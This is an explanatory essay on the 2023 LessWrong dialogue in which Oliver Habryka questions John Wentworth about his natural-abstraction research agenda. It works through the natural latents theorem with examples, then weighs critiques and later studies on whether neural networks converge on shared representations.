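# "Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda": the 2023 LessWrong dialogue and how it examines an alignment agenda

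## What the dialogue was and the ideas it assumes

*Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* is a written conversation published in autumn 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Oliver Habryka questions John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth studies abstraction, the way minds compress a world of countless particles into a manageable number of concepts such as "tree" or "water bottle". He also studies whether an AI will arrive at the same concepts as people do. The third participant, Wentworth's collaborator David Lorell, planned mostly to observe and occasionally joined in to clarify a point.

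### An application examined in public

The dialogue arose from Wentworth's application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's long-term prospects. He had asked for money for more research on "natural abstractions" and perhaps for products that would test his hypotheses. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, was evaluating the application. He liked much of Wentworth's earlier work, but Wentworth had written little about his current direction, and Habryka wanted to understand it at least broadly before finishing the evaluation. Habryka was also on the team that runs LessWrong, which had recently launched a feature for public dialogues, and he hoped that later readers would learn from the answers too.

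The Long-Term Future Fund had already funded Wentworth. Its *May 2021* (2021) report says that he received $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that four of the six managers gave the grant the highest possible score. Its *December 2021* (2021) report lists another $50,000. By 2023 money was tighter. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%) over those eleven months, and that its bar for funding peaked around September 2023. They also say that the fund leans towards making a grant when one manager is very excited about it and the others are neutral, which gives a single evaluator unusual weight.

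In January 2024 the fund awarded Wentworth a one-year stipend of $200,000 to continue the research, with products as a source of feedback. The award was about five times the fund's average grant in that period. Zhang and colleagues explain the reasoning behind a handful of grants, but not Wentworth's, so it is unclear how much the dialogue influenced the decision.

In a LessWrong dialogue, a few invited people write to each other in a shared editor, where they can see each other's replies as they are typed. In *Announcing Dialogues* (2023), the post that introduced the feature, Habryka suggests that participants who know their partner less well start with questions about something that makes them curious, publish after three or four substantial exchanges, and continue afterwards if they like. His conversation with Wentworth roughly followed this pattern, and it ended before he had asked many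 of his questions. The LessWrong team argued for the format in *New LessWrong feature* (2023), a post about matching dialogue partners, on the grounds that the best part of an event is often the hallway conversation, which normally goes unrecorded and where people share ideas that are nowhere near ready for a lecture. The format therefore suited Wentworth's agenda, which he had not yet written up.

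The dialogue's informality made it harder to follow. One reader called the format "super frustrating to read" and asked for a summary or a version that was not a conversation. For example, Wentworth announces his main result early and says that it holds under "simple sufficient conditions", but he states those conditions only after a detour through computer programs that add numbers.

One commenter thought it bad that someone like Wentworth should have to justify his research to have an income. The commenter argued that researchers who know they must explain themselves to a funder will drift towards ideas that are easy to explain, because that need shapes what their minds search for in the background. The commenter granted that this bias helps beginners by stopping them from fooling themselves, but thought that experienced thinkers outgrow the need for it, and that funders should judge them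 by how they think rather than by what they currently believe. A second commenter was surprised that Habryka argued for publication when Wentworth wanted to hold back, and objected to making continued funding depend on incremental explanations of progress.

Wentworth replied that the talk about feedback had mostly concerned feedback for himself and Lorell, meaning outside signals that would show whether they had lost contact with reality. It was "a discussion about epistemics, not a negotiation over preconditions of funding". This answers the suggestion that Habryka was setting terms. It does less to answer the first reader's worry, which arises whenever a researcher knows that his questioner also has a say over his income, as Habryka had told Wentworth in his opening message. On the other hand, the reader's remedy requires a funder to identify people who no longer fool themselves, and Wentworth,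 who was looking for outside checks on his own work, did not assume he was one of them.

### Habryka's opening guess

Habryka started with what he called a strawman, that Wentworth was working on "ontology identification/manipulation, just like everyone else these days". An ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world, and identifying an AI's ontology means finding out what its concepts are. "Everyone else" referred to the alignment theorist Paul Christiano, some of the AI company Anthropic's work on interpreting and steering its models, and some of the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI risk.

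Habryka associated this line of research with three themes. Researchers try to map people's concepts onto the concepts an AI would use when it reasons and pursues goals. They also want at least a rough account of how an AI reasoned its way to a given conclusion. And they keep running into the problem of how to combine two arguments that divide up reality in different ways, which he called "ontology combination". He saw that problem at the centre of Christiano's work on heuristic arguments, which aims to make informal reasoning about neural networks precise, and also in Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings.

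Habryka was not confident that any of this matched what Wentworth did, and he had not noticed much progress in the area. His running joke about Christiano's programme was that to align an AI one would "first have to formalize all of epistemology", the theory of knowledge. He thought this was a cool goal but did not expect anyone to reach it in the next few years.

The guess was right about the subject but too broad in scale. *The Plan − 2023 Version*, a statement of Wentworth's aims from the end of 2023, makes discovering an AI's ontology a central task. But Wentworth answered the guess with a theorem about how certain concepts in one model relate to concepts in another, which is much narrower than a method for reconciling any two bodies of reasoning. Habryka's pessimism about formalizing epistemology therefore does not automatically apply to the theorem. To understand what the theorem is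 about, a newcomer needs some vocabulary that the speakers took for granted.

### The vocabulary

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each way that things might turn out. A receptionist who sees two colleagues, Anna and Ben, come in every morning has such a model if she knows roughly how often each is late and how often both are. The model's observables are the quantities it predicts that someone can check, here the two arrivals. The dialogue uses X for all the observables together and divides them into chunks, X1, X2 and so on. Anna's arrival is one chunk and Ben's is another.

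The receptionist cannot see the railway, but supposes that both colleagues use the same line and that the line sometimes fails. The state of the line is a latent variable, or latent, meaning a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the observables. The dialogue writes latents as Λ (lambda) and uses them to represent concepts.

Suppose the line fails on 20% of mornings. Each colleague is late with probability 90% when it fails and 10% when it runs, and nothing else connects their arrivals. Ben is then late on 26% of all mornings. On mornings when Anna is late, the probability that Ben is late rises to about 65%, because her lateness is evidence that the line has failed. But if the receptionist hears on the radio that the line has failed, the probability is 90% whether or not Anna has turned up, so her lateness is no longer informative. This is called conditional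 independence, because the two arrivals are independent given the state of the line. In the dialogue's language, the latent mediates between the two chunks.

The speakers write such facts with arrows, a notation they take from Bayes nets, which are diagrams of the dependencies in a probabilistic model. The expression Λ → Λ′ → X means that once you know Λ′, learning Λ as well tells you nothing more about X. In symbols,

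P(X | Λ, Λ′) = P(X | Λ′).

Let Λ be a storm, Λ′ the state of the train line and X people's arrivals. If storms delay people only by stopping trains, then someone who already knows that the line is down learns nothing more about arrivals from the weather report. The arrows in Λ → Λ′ → X run from cause to effect here, but the notation does not require that. Conditional independence is symmetric, so X → Λ′ → Λ makes the same claim. The non-causal reading matters to Wentworth because he wants to compare latents from two different models, where neither need cause the other.

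A model's latents together make up its ontology. A tenant thinks of a flat as a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom, while an electrician thinks of it as a set of circuits. Both may correctly predict which lights will go out when a fuse blows, but no single circuit corresponds to "kitchen". People who want to understand an AI face a harder version of this problem. They can see that its predictions match theirs without knowing what concepts it used to make them.

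A theory of impact, a term borrowed from funders, is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lead to a good outcome. For example, someone who surveys ponds for mosquito larvae might hope that the town will read the survey and drain the worst ponds, so that fewer people catch malaria. If the town never reads it, even an excellent survey may prevent no cases. Habryka asked Wentworth for a compressed version of his theory of impact, from theorems about latents to "AI not killing everyone".

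### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's chain depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he had named some years earlier. It holds that many different minds in the same environment come to use roughly the same concepts. In a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, his favourite illustration was the water bottle on the table in front of him. The bottle contains about a mole of particles, on the order of 10^23, but because it is solid, six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Any creature or machine that has to pick up the bottle would do well to track those numbers and ignore the molecules.

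In the interview, Wentworth broke the hypothesis into parts: the physical world has a broad class of abstractions, many kinds of agents converge on them, and they are mostly the ones humans use. To explain where they come from, he proposed that an abstraction consists mostly of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it, since noise wipes out nearly everything else. He had proved a version of this, the telephone theorem, for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. In such a world, only information that is passed along almost perfectly stays relevant over a long distance.

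As a reason to expect minds to agree, Wentworth pointed to babies, who learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and everything else. A learner with no prior expectations would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures to find the right one. Babies must therefore begin with strong expectations about which groupings deserve a word. The arithmetic is persuasive, but it doesn't show where those expectations come from. They could reflect the structure of the world, as the hypothesis requires, or a peculiarity of human brains that no AI would share.

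*The Plan − 2023 Version* makes an argument from physics that is stronger on this point because it applies to any mind. If many billiard balls bounce around a table and you are even slightly unsure how they started, then after a while their total energy is the only fact about the start that still helps you predict them. Only near-perfect knowledge of the starting positions would remove this limit, and even a superintelligence would lack that. However, billiard balls are an easy case, and nobody has a comparable calculation for things people care about, like health and fairness.

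Wentworth also conceded to Filan that good performance does not by itself force a system to use shared concepts. A system could scramble all its inputs, work on what looks like pure noise, and unscramble the results at the end without performing any worse. He expected training and evolution to rule this out by favouring strategies that keep working when circumstances or internal settings change a little, but his mathematics did not yet cover which agents would converge. The same issue arises in a reader's comment on the dialogue, which asked whether ChatGPT has developed the abstractions of justice and charity in Wentworth's sense, given that it can define justice and make up stories about charity. Its fluency is some evidence that it has, but the hypothesis is about the system's internals, so testing it requires examining them.

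In late 2023, Wentworth regarded understanding abstraction as a bottleneck on many different routes to safe AI, and so worth working on whichever route was taken. He worked mainly on finding out which structures in an environment count as natural abstractions. He thought that researchers in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, were on the right track to finding which structures inside a trained system serve as its natural units of representation. He hoped that the two efforts would lead to a "grand theorem" showing that the inner structures correspond to the outer ones, after which people could find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts and direct its search for plans toward that goal. He and Lorell talked through test cases such as a simulated rigid object and tried out promising ideas in toy worlds such as the Game of Life. They had also spent the past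 couple of months on an image generator, which they meant to turn into a simple product if it worked. He would change strategy only if he thought that 18 to 24 months remained. He considered a framework called natural latents the year's clearest progress, and he gave Habryka a result from that work in reply to the opening guess.

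## Getting the central claim stated and testing it on examples

Wentworth's result is about two probabilistic models that make the same predictions about some observables X but use different latents. He asked Habryka to picture two image generators that produce basically the same distribution of images with different internal architectures. The result gives conditions under which a latent in one generator must have a definite relation to latents in the other.

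The first model has to contain a latent, Λ, that meets two conditions over some division of X into chunks. One is mediation, or independence given Λ. For two chunks,

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ).

The other condition is redundancy. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, this means that you can drop any one chunk and still estimate Λ precisely from the rest. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask for more: every single chunk must fix Λ by itself, so that there are functions f1 and f2 with

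Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

With only two chunks, the versions are the same, because dropping one chunk leaves only the other. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The receptionist's train line meets only the first condition. Anna's lateness raises the probability of a failure only to about 69%, so one arrival does not reveal the state of the line. Suppose instead that the receptionist watches two offices, each with fifty people who commute on that line. When the line fails, about 45 people in each office are late, and when it runs, about five are. She can tell from either office alone whether the line has failed, so the state of the line is very nearly a natural latent over the two offices.

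Take any latent Λ′ in the second model. The theorem has two halves:

- If Λ′ mediates between the same chunks, then Λ′ determines Λ.
- If Λ′ is redundant over the same chunks, then Λ determines Λ′.

So a natural latent is both the largest redundant latent and the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it. If both models have a natural latent over the same chunks, each latent determines the other.

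In the dialogue Wentworth made a slightly weaker claim, written Λ → Λ′ → X in the first case and Λ′ → Λ → X in the second. It is weaker because it allows a latent to include irrelevant noise. A later addendum to *Natural Latents: The Math*, the December 2023 post that set out the proofs, gives the example of a latent that consists of a coin's bias and the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. The rainfall gives no information about the flips, so the arrows still hold, but someone whose latent is the bias alone cannot work out the rainfall. The 2025 version excludes such cases by making Λ a function of the observables.

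### Why it holds

Habryka asked for a rough proof outline during the conversation, then put it off in favour of higher-level questions. The proof for the exact case with two chunks is short. The equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) involves only observables, so if it holds in the first model, it also holds in the second, which makes the same predictions. In the second model, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ′, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. Because these two quantities are also always equal, the probability p of any value given Λ′ satisfies p = p², so p is 0 or 1. Λ therefore has only one possible value given Λ′. Swapping the roles of the two latents proves the second half of the theorem.

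*Natural Latents: The Math* compares the mediator to a pipe that is the only route by which information gets from one chunk to the other. If you can read a fact off each chunk separately, it must have come through the pipe, so you can also read it off the pipe.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and she wants a guarantee that Λ is a function of whatever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X1 itself, which counts as a mediator because X1 is trivially independent of X2 once X1 is known. The guarantee therefore requires Λ to be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so Λ must be a function of X2 as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the argument has to assume Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could pick a constant, which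 is a function of everything but useless.

The converse shows that no weaker condition is enough if Bob may use any mediator. It leaves open whether a weaker condition would be enough for the mediators that minds actually use. The proof depends on allowing for a strange kind of mind, one whose concept of a room is the complete microscopic state of half the room.

### Coins, and what approximation costs

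Hardly anything in the world satisfies these conditions exactly. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example. A random bit is an exact natural latent over the pair formed by itself and a perfect copy. If there is a 1% chance that a fresh coin flip replaces the copy, the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information out of a possible 1, but the only common quantity their holders can compute with certainty is a constant. The original bit still works as a common quantity if they accept an error of about 0.05 bits. The theory is therefore useful only if small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusion.

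They do, as long as the two models agree exactly on the observables. Wentworth and Lorell measure the redundancy error by how uncertain you remain about the latent after seeing one chunk, in bits, where a fair coin flip is worth one bit. The mediation error measures how far the chunks are from independence given the mediator. With two chunks, the mediator leaves at most this much uncertainty about the redundant latent:

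mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the batches with no error. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always have the same median unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the median is then close to a toss-up, so the average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias can predict the median to within about 0.12 bits. This can be tightened to 0.058, because Carol can compute the first median exactly from the first batch, so only one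 of the two redundancy errors counts.

With only two single flips of the same coin, the bias still mediates between the flips, but one flip gives very little information about it. A constant is perfectly redundant but explains none of the correlation between the flips. *Natural Latents: The Math* concludes that no good natural latent exists here, because there is too little data to determine what connects them.

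*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers two observers who each see a long run of rolls of one biased die. However long the runs are, adding the second observer's run to the first's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her about half a bit more information. The full bias therefore never becomes perfectly redundant. For comparison, a batch of 1,000 flips of Carol's coin carries about 4.4 bits of information about its bias. A coarse summary such as the median avoids this redundancy error, but it no longer explains all the correlation between the batches. The two errors generally trade off against each other, so a concept that two observers can both recover reliably may have to be cruder than the one that fully explains what they see.

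In the general version of the theorem, the error bound also grows with the number of chunks, so treating 1,000 die rolls as 1,000 chunks gives a poor guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping the rolls into two chunks of 500.

Agents that agree only approximately about the observables pose a more serious problem. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's theory a probability of 2^-50, about one in 10^15. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of evidence by the standard measure, yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and the second agent's is empty.

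One commenter doubted that this was a defect, since a short scientific paper can rightly overturn the way researchers divide up the brain. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way of constructing latents that behaves better in this example, with a general guarantee that they called mediocre. The gap still matters for the intended use, because a person and a more capable AI will rarely make identical predictions about anything complicated. In the 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a reader hoped for a version with approximate agreement. The reply was that the theorems are still not always robust to this, though a variant based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, gets around the problem to some extent.

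### Habryka's examples

Without these calculations in front of him, Habryka tested his understanding on his own example, in which two programs add numbers up to about 100, one using integers and the other floating-point numbers. The programs give the same answers but represent the numbers differently internally, and he expected the result to give something like a way to use one program's representation inside the other.

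Wentworth replied that they first had to find a suitable latent, and suggested the carry from the ones place to the tens place. In 27 + 35 = 62, the ones digits (7, 5 and 2) show that there was a carry, and so do the tens digits (2, 3 and 6). If the digits of the inputs are independent of each other, the carry also mediates between the two places, so it is an exact natural latent. Anything in the floating-point program that mediated between ones and tens would have to contain the carry. But a program that works in binary doesn't need such a mediator. Wentworth thought there was little interesting to say about this pair of programs, because the input and output numbers were "already compressed". The theorem is more useful where many parts of the world repeat the same information, as the patches of a photograph do.

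The adder example revealed a misreading. Habryka had taken Λ → Λ′ → X to mean that one can always find a suitable Λ. He now asked whether it meant only that the relation holds *if* some Λ meets the conditions. Wentworth confirmed this, so the theorem does not guarantee that such a Λ exists.

Wentworth's standard example of a Λ that does exist was the temperature of a gas. The microscopic states of two well-separated chunks of gas are approximately independent given the temperature, and you can measure the temperature precisely in either chunk. Any latent that mediates between the chunks must therefore include the temperature. It may also include other information, such as the result of an unrelated die roll or the position of every molecule in one chunk. A redundant latent may contain less than the temperature, for instance only whether the gas is above 50°C.

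Habryka restated this correctly, then pointed out that a system that predicts the gas need not have any latent that mediates between distant chunks, since it "could just be a big pre-computed lookup table". Wentworth agreed. He thought there were reasons to expect models with many mediators to be useful for a wide range of purposes, but called that "a separate story". The 2025 paper sketches one such reason. If a system must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow internal channel, it will tend to pass along the smallest sufficient summary, which is the natural latent if there is one. This is an intuition about efficient systems, and the theorem itself permits the lookup table. Whether real neural networks contain such latents is an empirical question.

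Habryka found it hard to think of realistic cases of redundancy, so Wentworth offered everyday ones. You can learn a lot about 2009 Toyota Corollas in general by looking at a few of them, and a lot about a species' typical genome, body shape and growth by looking at a few of its members. If individual Corollas are also roughly independent given their shared characteristics, those characteristics form an approximate natural latent. You don't need to know what the shared characteristics are to include them in your model. For example, a species' genome can be a latent in your model before anyone has sequenced it.

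The oak tree was the most ambitious example. In a modern model, a small sample of oaks is enough to work out the species' typical genome. In an imagined medieval model, oaks are alike because of a mysterious essence of oakness, and they are approximately independent given that essence. Wentworth concluded that the essence must implicitly include the genome, because someone who knew the essence could learn nothing more about the typical sequence from the oaks.

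This claim depends heavily on both models making the same predictions about the observables. A sample of oaks may not reveal the genome at all if the observables are the shapes of leaves and acorns. If they include the results of DNA tests, the medieval model has to predict those results as well as the modern one does, and a historical believer in essences had no such model. The example shows that two theories can share a concept without sharing any vocabulary for it, but only if they already make the same predictions about the evidence.

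### The number carved into two oaks

Habryka then proposed a counterexample in which Wentworth carves his social security number into two oak trees. Let Λ be the typical oak genome with that number added. If you examine all the oaks except one, your sample still includes at least one carved tree, so you can recover both the genome and the number. Λ therefore passes the redundancy test as Wentworth had stated it, even though the number is surely not part of the medieval essence of oakness.

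The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because an essence that omits the number is not a mediator. If you know everything about this essence and then read the number on one of the two carved trees, you can predict the number on the other. The trees are still correlated given the essence, so the theorem's premise is false here and the theorem doesn't require the essence to contain Λ. Habryka came close to this answer when he suggested that the example might fail because the trees are not independent without knowledge of the number, but he said he couldn't make it work out.

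In his replies, Wentworth mostly revised the conditions so that they would give the intuitive answer. He first strengthened redundancy by requiring that you can still estimate Λ after dropping more than one tree. If you drop both carved trees, you lose the number but can still estimate the genome from the others. He said that in practice they usually want a stronger requirement like this. The number also fails the 2025 definition, which requires every chunk alone to determine Λ, because an uncarved oak doesn't determine the number.

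The second repair weakened mediation to require only that *most* chunks be independent given the latent. The essence then qualifies, because independence fails only for the pair of carved trees. Wentworth said the conclusions still hold, because you can pick out some independent chunks and build the argument on those.

This is right only if Λ is redundant over the chunks you pick. If you relax mediation to "most chunks" but still test redundancy by dropping any one tree from the whole forest, Habryka's example becomes a real counterexample, because the essence mediates between most of the trees and Λ passes the test, but the essence still does not determine the number. Both conditions must therefore apply to the same selection of trees. A selection in which the essence mediates contains at most one carved tree, and dropping that tree removes the number. A reply in the 2025 LessWrong discussion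 makes this requirement explicit by allowing any subset of at least two chunks over which the mediation and redundancy conditions both hold.

Wentworth was more interested in what would happen if he carved the number into a large share of all the oaks that ever exist. The number would then become part of what oaks have in common, and a natural part of the concept. People can change which concepts are natural by changing the world. A natural latent is therefore relative to an environment, and if one mind learned about oaks before the carving and another after, both could have good concepts that do not match.

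### An earlier test with two traders

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had questioned Wentworth in this way before. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of capable systems than single agents, partly because a market made up of agents will sometimes turn down a guaranteed gain. Soares restated the argument with two traders, Alice and Bob. Someone offers them a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice blocks the first deal and Bob blocks the second, although the two deals together would leave each of them $2 richer. Soares objected that traders who were smart and wanted the money would accept both deals, or make a side payment to share the gains.

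Wentworth called this something of an update. He noted that it relied on trades outside the market, and he maintained that many real systems, such as the body's organs competing for energy, miss such gains. Soares wrote up the exchange in his own words and supplied the concrete examples, but Wentworth said the write-up did not misrepresent him in any important way.

The example of the two traders raised a more serious objection than the carved oaks, because it undermined the inference from how simple markets behave to how very capable systems would behave. Habryka's example did not refute the theorem, but it showed that the theorem's conditions needed more careful wording. Both objections became clear only when someone described particular people or trees. Soares recalled making his point to Wentworth several times in abstract terms without getting it across.

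## Tracing the path from the theorem to safer AI

With the theorem roughly clear, Habryka asked how such research would help to prevent a catastrophe, and offered a short version for Wentworth to correct. On this version, people need to know when an AI will develop the same abstractions as they have. If they can then find and manipulate those abstractions, they can steer a powerful AI away from catastrophic outcomes. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, Wentworth replies with a chain of four steps:

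1. The theorem gives some reason to expect certain latents to match across minds.
2. Researchers can look for such latents in neural networks and see how well they match human concepts.
3. When more powerful AIs arrive, researchers can find the same concepts in them.
4. People can use these concepts as building blocks for more complex ones, and for whatever alignment machinery they want to make.

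This left open how the mechanism would work. Habryka guessed that people would get a weak AI to do things for reasons they roughly understand and like, then make a powerful AI act for roughly the same reasons. Wentworth accepted this as one possible use, but he usually pictured people decoding enough of the AI's internal language to state something they want in it, then aiming the AI's internal search process at that goal. He calls this "retargeting the search", and it adds a fifth step to the chain.

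The two versions differ in what the powerful AI keeps from the weak one. Suppose a weak AI dispatches ambulances by a rule that people understand. In Habryka's version, the powerful AI should follow roughly the same reasoning, so its behaviour stays predictable. In Wentworth's version, it may save lives in a way nobody has thought of, as long as "saving lives" still means what people meant by it. Wentworth's version allows the AI to be more useful, but it depends much more on getting the concept right.

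### Whether minds share latents

The first step requires two minds to agree about the observables and to contain latents that meet the theorem's conditions. For any environment, you can check a proposed latent by measuring how far it falls short of the mediation and redundancy conditions. It is harder to show that minds in general will use such latents, and the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

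Nate Soares shared Wentworth's hope that everyday concepts like "window" have a weaker form of the property that makes energy a useful concept even for a superintelligence. But when Soares reviewed the mathematics in 2023, he found the technical ideas oversold. The theorem he examined worked only with infinitely many variables, while the number of windows is finite. Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard the finite case was.

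The natural latents theorem fixes that problem, because its error bound holds for two finite chunks. Soares's other doubt remains, which is that he expects a definition loose enough to include windows to allow a great many natural abstractions, and a mind's architecture, training and goals to determine which ones it uses.

Martín Soto pressed Wentworth on whether the right abstraction depends on a person's goals. You can't work out where one particle is from the pressure of a gas, so someone who cares about that particle seems to need a different abstraction. Wentworth answered that this person still can't do better than pressure, temperature and volume, because the gas is chaotic and no realistic observation is precise enough to follow the particle. But he agreed that a mind with different senses could arrive at different summaries.

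Soto then asked why this did not threaten the plan, since an AI might come to care about some microscopic pattern that people ignore. Wentworth compared the AIs he worries about to someone playing a game without knowing how to win until late in the game. Such a player benefits from gathering resources and learning about everything, and can pick up new abstractions when they turn out to matter. He also expected such an AI to already keep track of the most broadly useful abstractions, including general facts about humans. Soto found this reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument. Wentworth's reply makes a good case that a general AI *could* use human concepts, but retargeting requires those concepts to be present in the AI when people look for them.

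### Finding them inside a network

A network could store the temperature of a gas in one neuron or spread it over thousands. The theorem applies equally to both, so it doesn't help a researcher find where the temperature is stored. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) made this one of their main complaints in *Natural Abstractions*, a critique from before the natural latents result. They also separated the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them; the first could be true even if the second is false.

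Wentworth agreed that an account of encoding was missing and said that developing one had become his main project. It was still missing more than two years later. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), you can learn a lot from natural latents about what information a system must pass around, but much less about how to represent it.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth explains why he would not just pick a unit, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activations, and start interpreting the network with it. Units that people choose because they are easy to measure tend to respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth concludes that people chose the wrong units, whereas many researchers conclude that networks are irreducibly messy. He points to biology, where random mutations can connect genes in almost any way, but the networks that evolution produces are full of patterns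 people can understand. The biological evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't identify the right units for a neural network.

The three critics also wanted more precision and more experiments. Nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, they could find no major empirical test. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, not to build a defensible case. He also thought it was a waste of effort to formalize an idea before finding the right definition. The critics partly sympathized, but thought more precision would get him to true results faster.

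A reader of the 2023 dialogue complained that the work seemed to be all about random variables and causal diagrams, while other research had located concepts like "truth-telling" and "Arabic" in real language models. The comparison is fair as a measure of results but less fair as an argument against the theory, because finding a direction that tracks truth-telling in one model does not show that the next model will have it too.

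### Evidence that networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks on a large scale and proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main measure uses pictures with captions. For each picture, you list the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of picture-caption pairs that appear in both lists, and it rose with the models' capability. With the 1,024 pairs they used, unrelated models would score about 1%.

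*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions that can match by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The paper corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

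They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

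*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison confused two things, because it set a local measure that ignores distances against global measures that depend on them. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores distances, using the shortest tree of links that connects all the items. The models' trees overlapped more than chance in all 204 pairs, and the overlap generally grew with model size.

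When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the score fell to 35% of its original value at a moderate setting and to 5.5% at a strict one. At the strict setting, a mismatch of only 1% removes almost two thirds of a link's weight. More tellingly, the score's growth with model size also faded.

Shortly afterwards, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the "global" measure mostly repeated the local one. They also found that correcting a maximum over many layers can remove the trend in CKA. When they compared models at a fixed depth, the trend kept its direction. They regard global convergence as an open question, so the best-supported finding is that models agree about which items are neighbours.

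Even this depends on how many items are compared. According to Shi and colleagues, another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap collapses on larger sets if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Among a thousand photographs, a beagle's nearest neighbours may be other dogs. Among millions, they may be nearly identical beagles, and models can agree on the broad grouping without agreeing on these finer matches. The overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the set. This pattern would suit Wentworth reasonably well, because he needs models to agree on "dog" more than on which beagles look most alike.

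There is also a proof for a simplified case, deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps of real ones (Ziyin and Chuang, *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*). Two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data, end up with the same representation apart from a rotation. Most solutions with equally low error lack this property. The networks reach a solution that has it because of the noise in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network on small random batches of data.

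In this toy case, the result bears out Wentworth's guess that training rules out the scrambled representations that good performance alone would allow. But the proof can fail in at least six ways, including when the training data is unrelated or when training omits the noise. Because the agreement comes from the training method, the proof gives little reason to expect a match with human brains, which learn differently.

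*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) provides the strongest warning. Usama and Chang gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models from eight families and used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar the models' layers were. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's success or failure became detectable and 0.274 in later layers. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics.

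Networks with random weights scored 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the raw similarity probably comes from the architecture. That fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that uncorrected CKA is inflated. But inflation from width does not easily explain the sharp drop between early and late layers, since a model's layers usually have the same width. The drop counts more against Habryka's picture than against Wentworth's. Models that encode a problem in similar ways may still solve it for different reasons, which matters most if you want a powerful AI to inherit a weak one's reasons.

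None of these studies measured mediation or redundancy, so none directly tests natural latents. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a philosophical critique from 2026, argues that two models can show similar patterns without representing the same thing, and suggests looking at what a representation does in the system. The pictures and text also come from people, so models may agree because their training data has a shared human source. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), hardly anyone has studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, which are closer to the planning AIs Wentworth has in mind.

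### Carrying concepts over to a successor

Wentworth's third step applies if the more powerful AI still has latents that meet "one or both conditions", which he says people can check in principle. The consequences depend on which condition they meet. Suppose people have expressed a goal using a natural latent in the old model. If the new model has a mediator over the same chunks, it contains the old concept, but people have to extract it. If the new model has only a redundant latent, that latent may be too coarse to state the original goal.

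The guarantee also assumes that the two models make the same predictions, but people build a successor hoping it will predict better. Tiny differences in predictions can break the theorem in contrived cases. Neighbour overlap grows with capability, which is some evidence that the problem is milder in practice, but only over the range of models researchers have tested.

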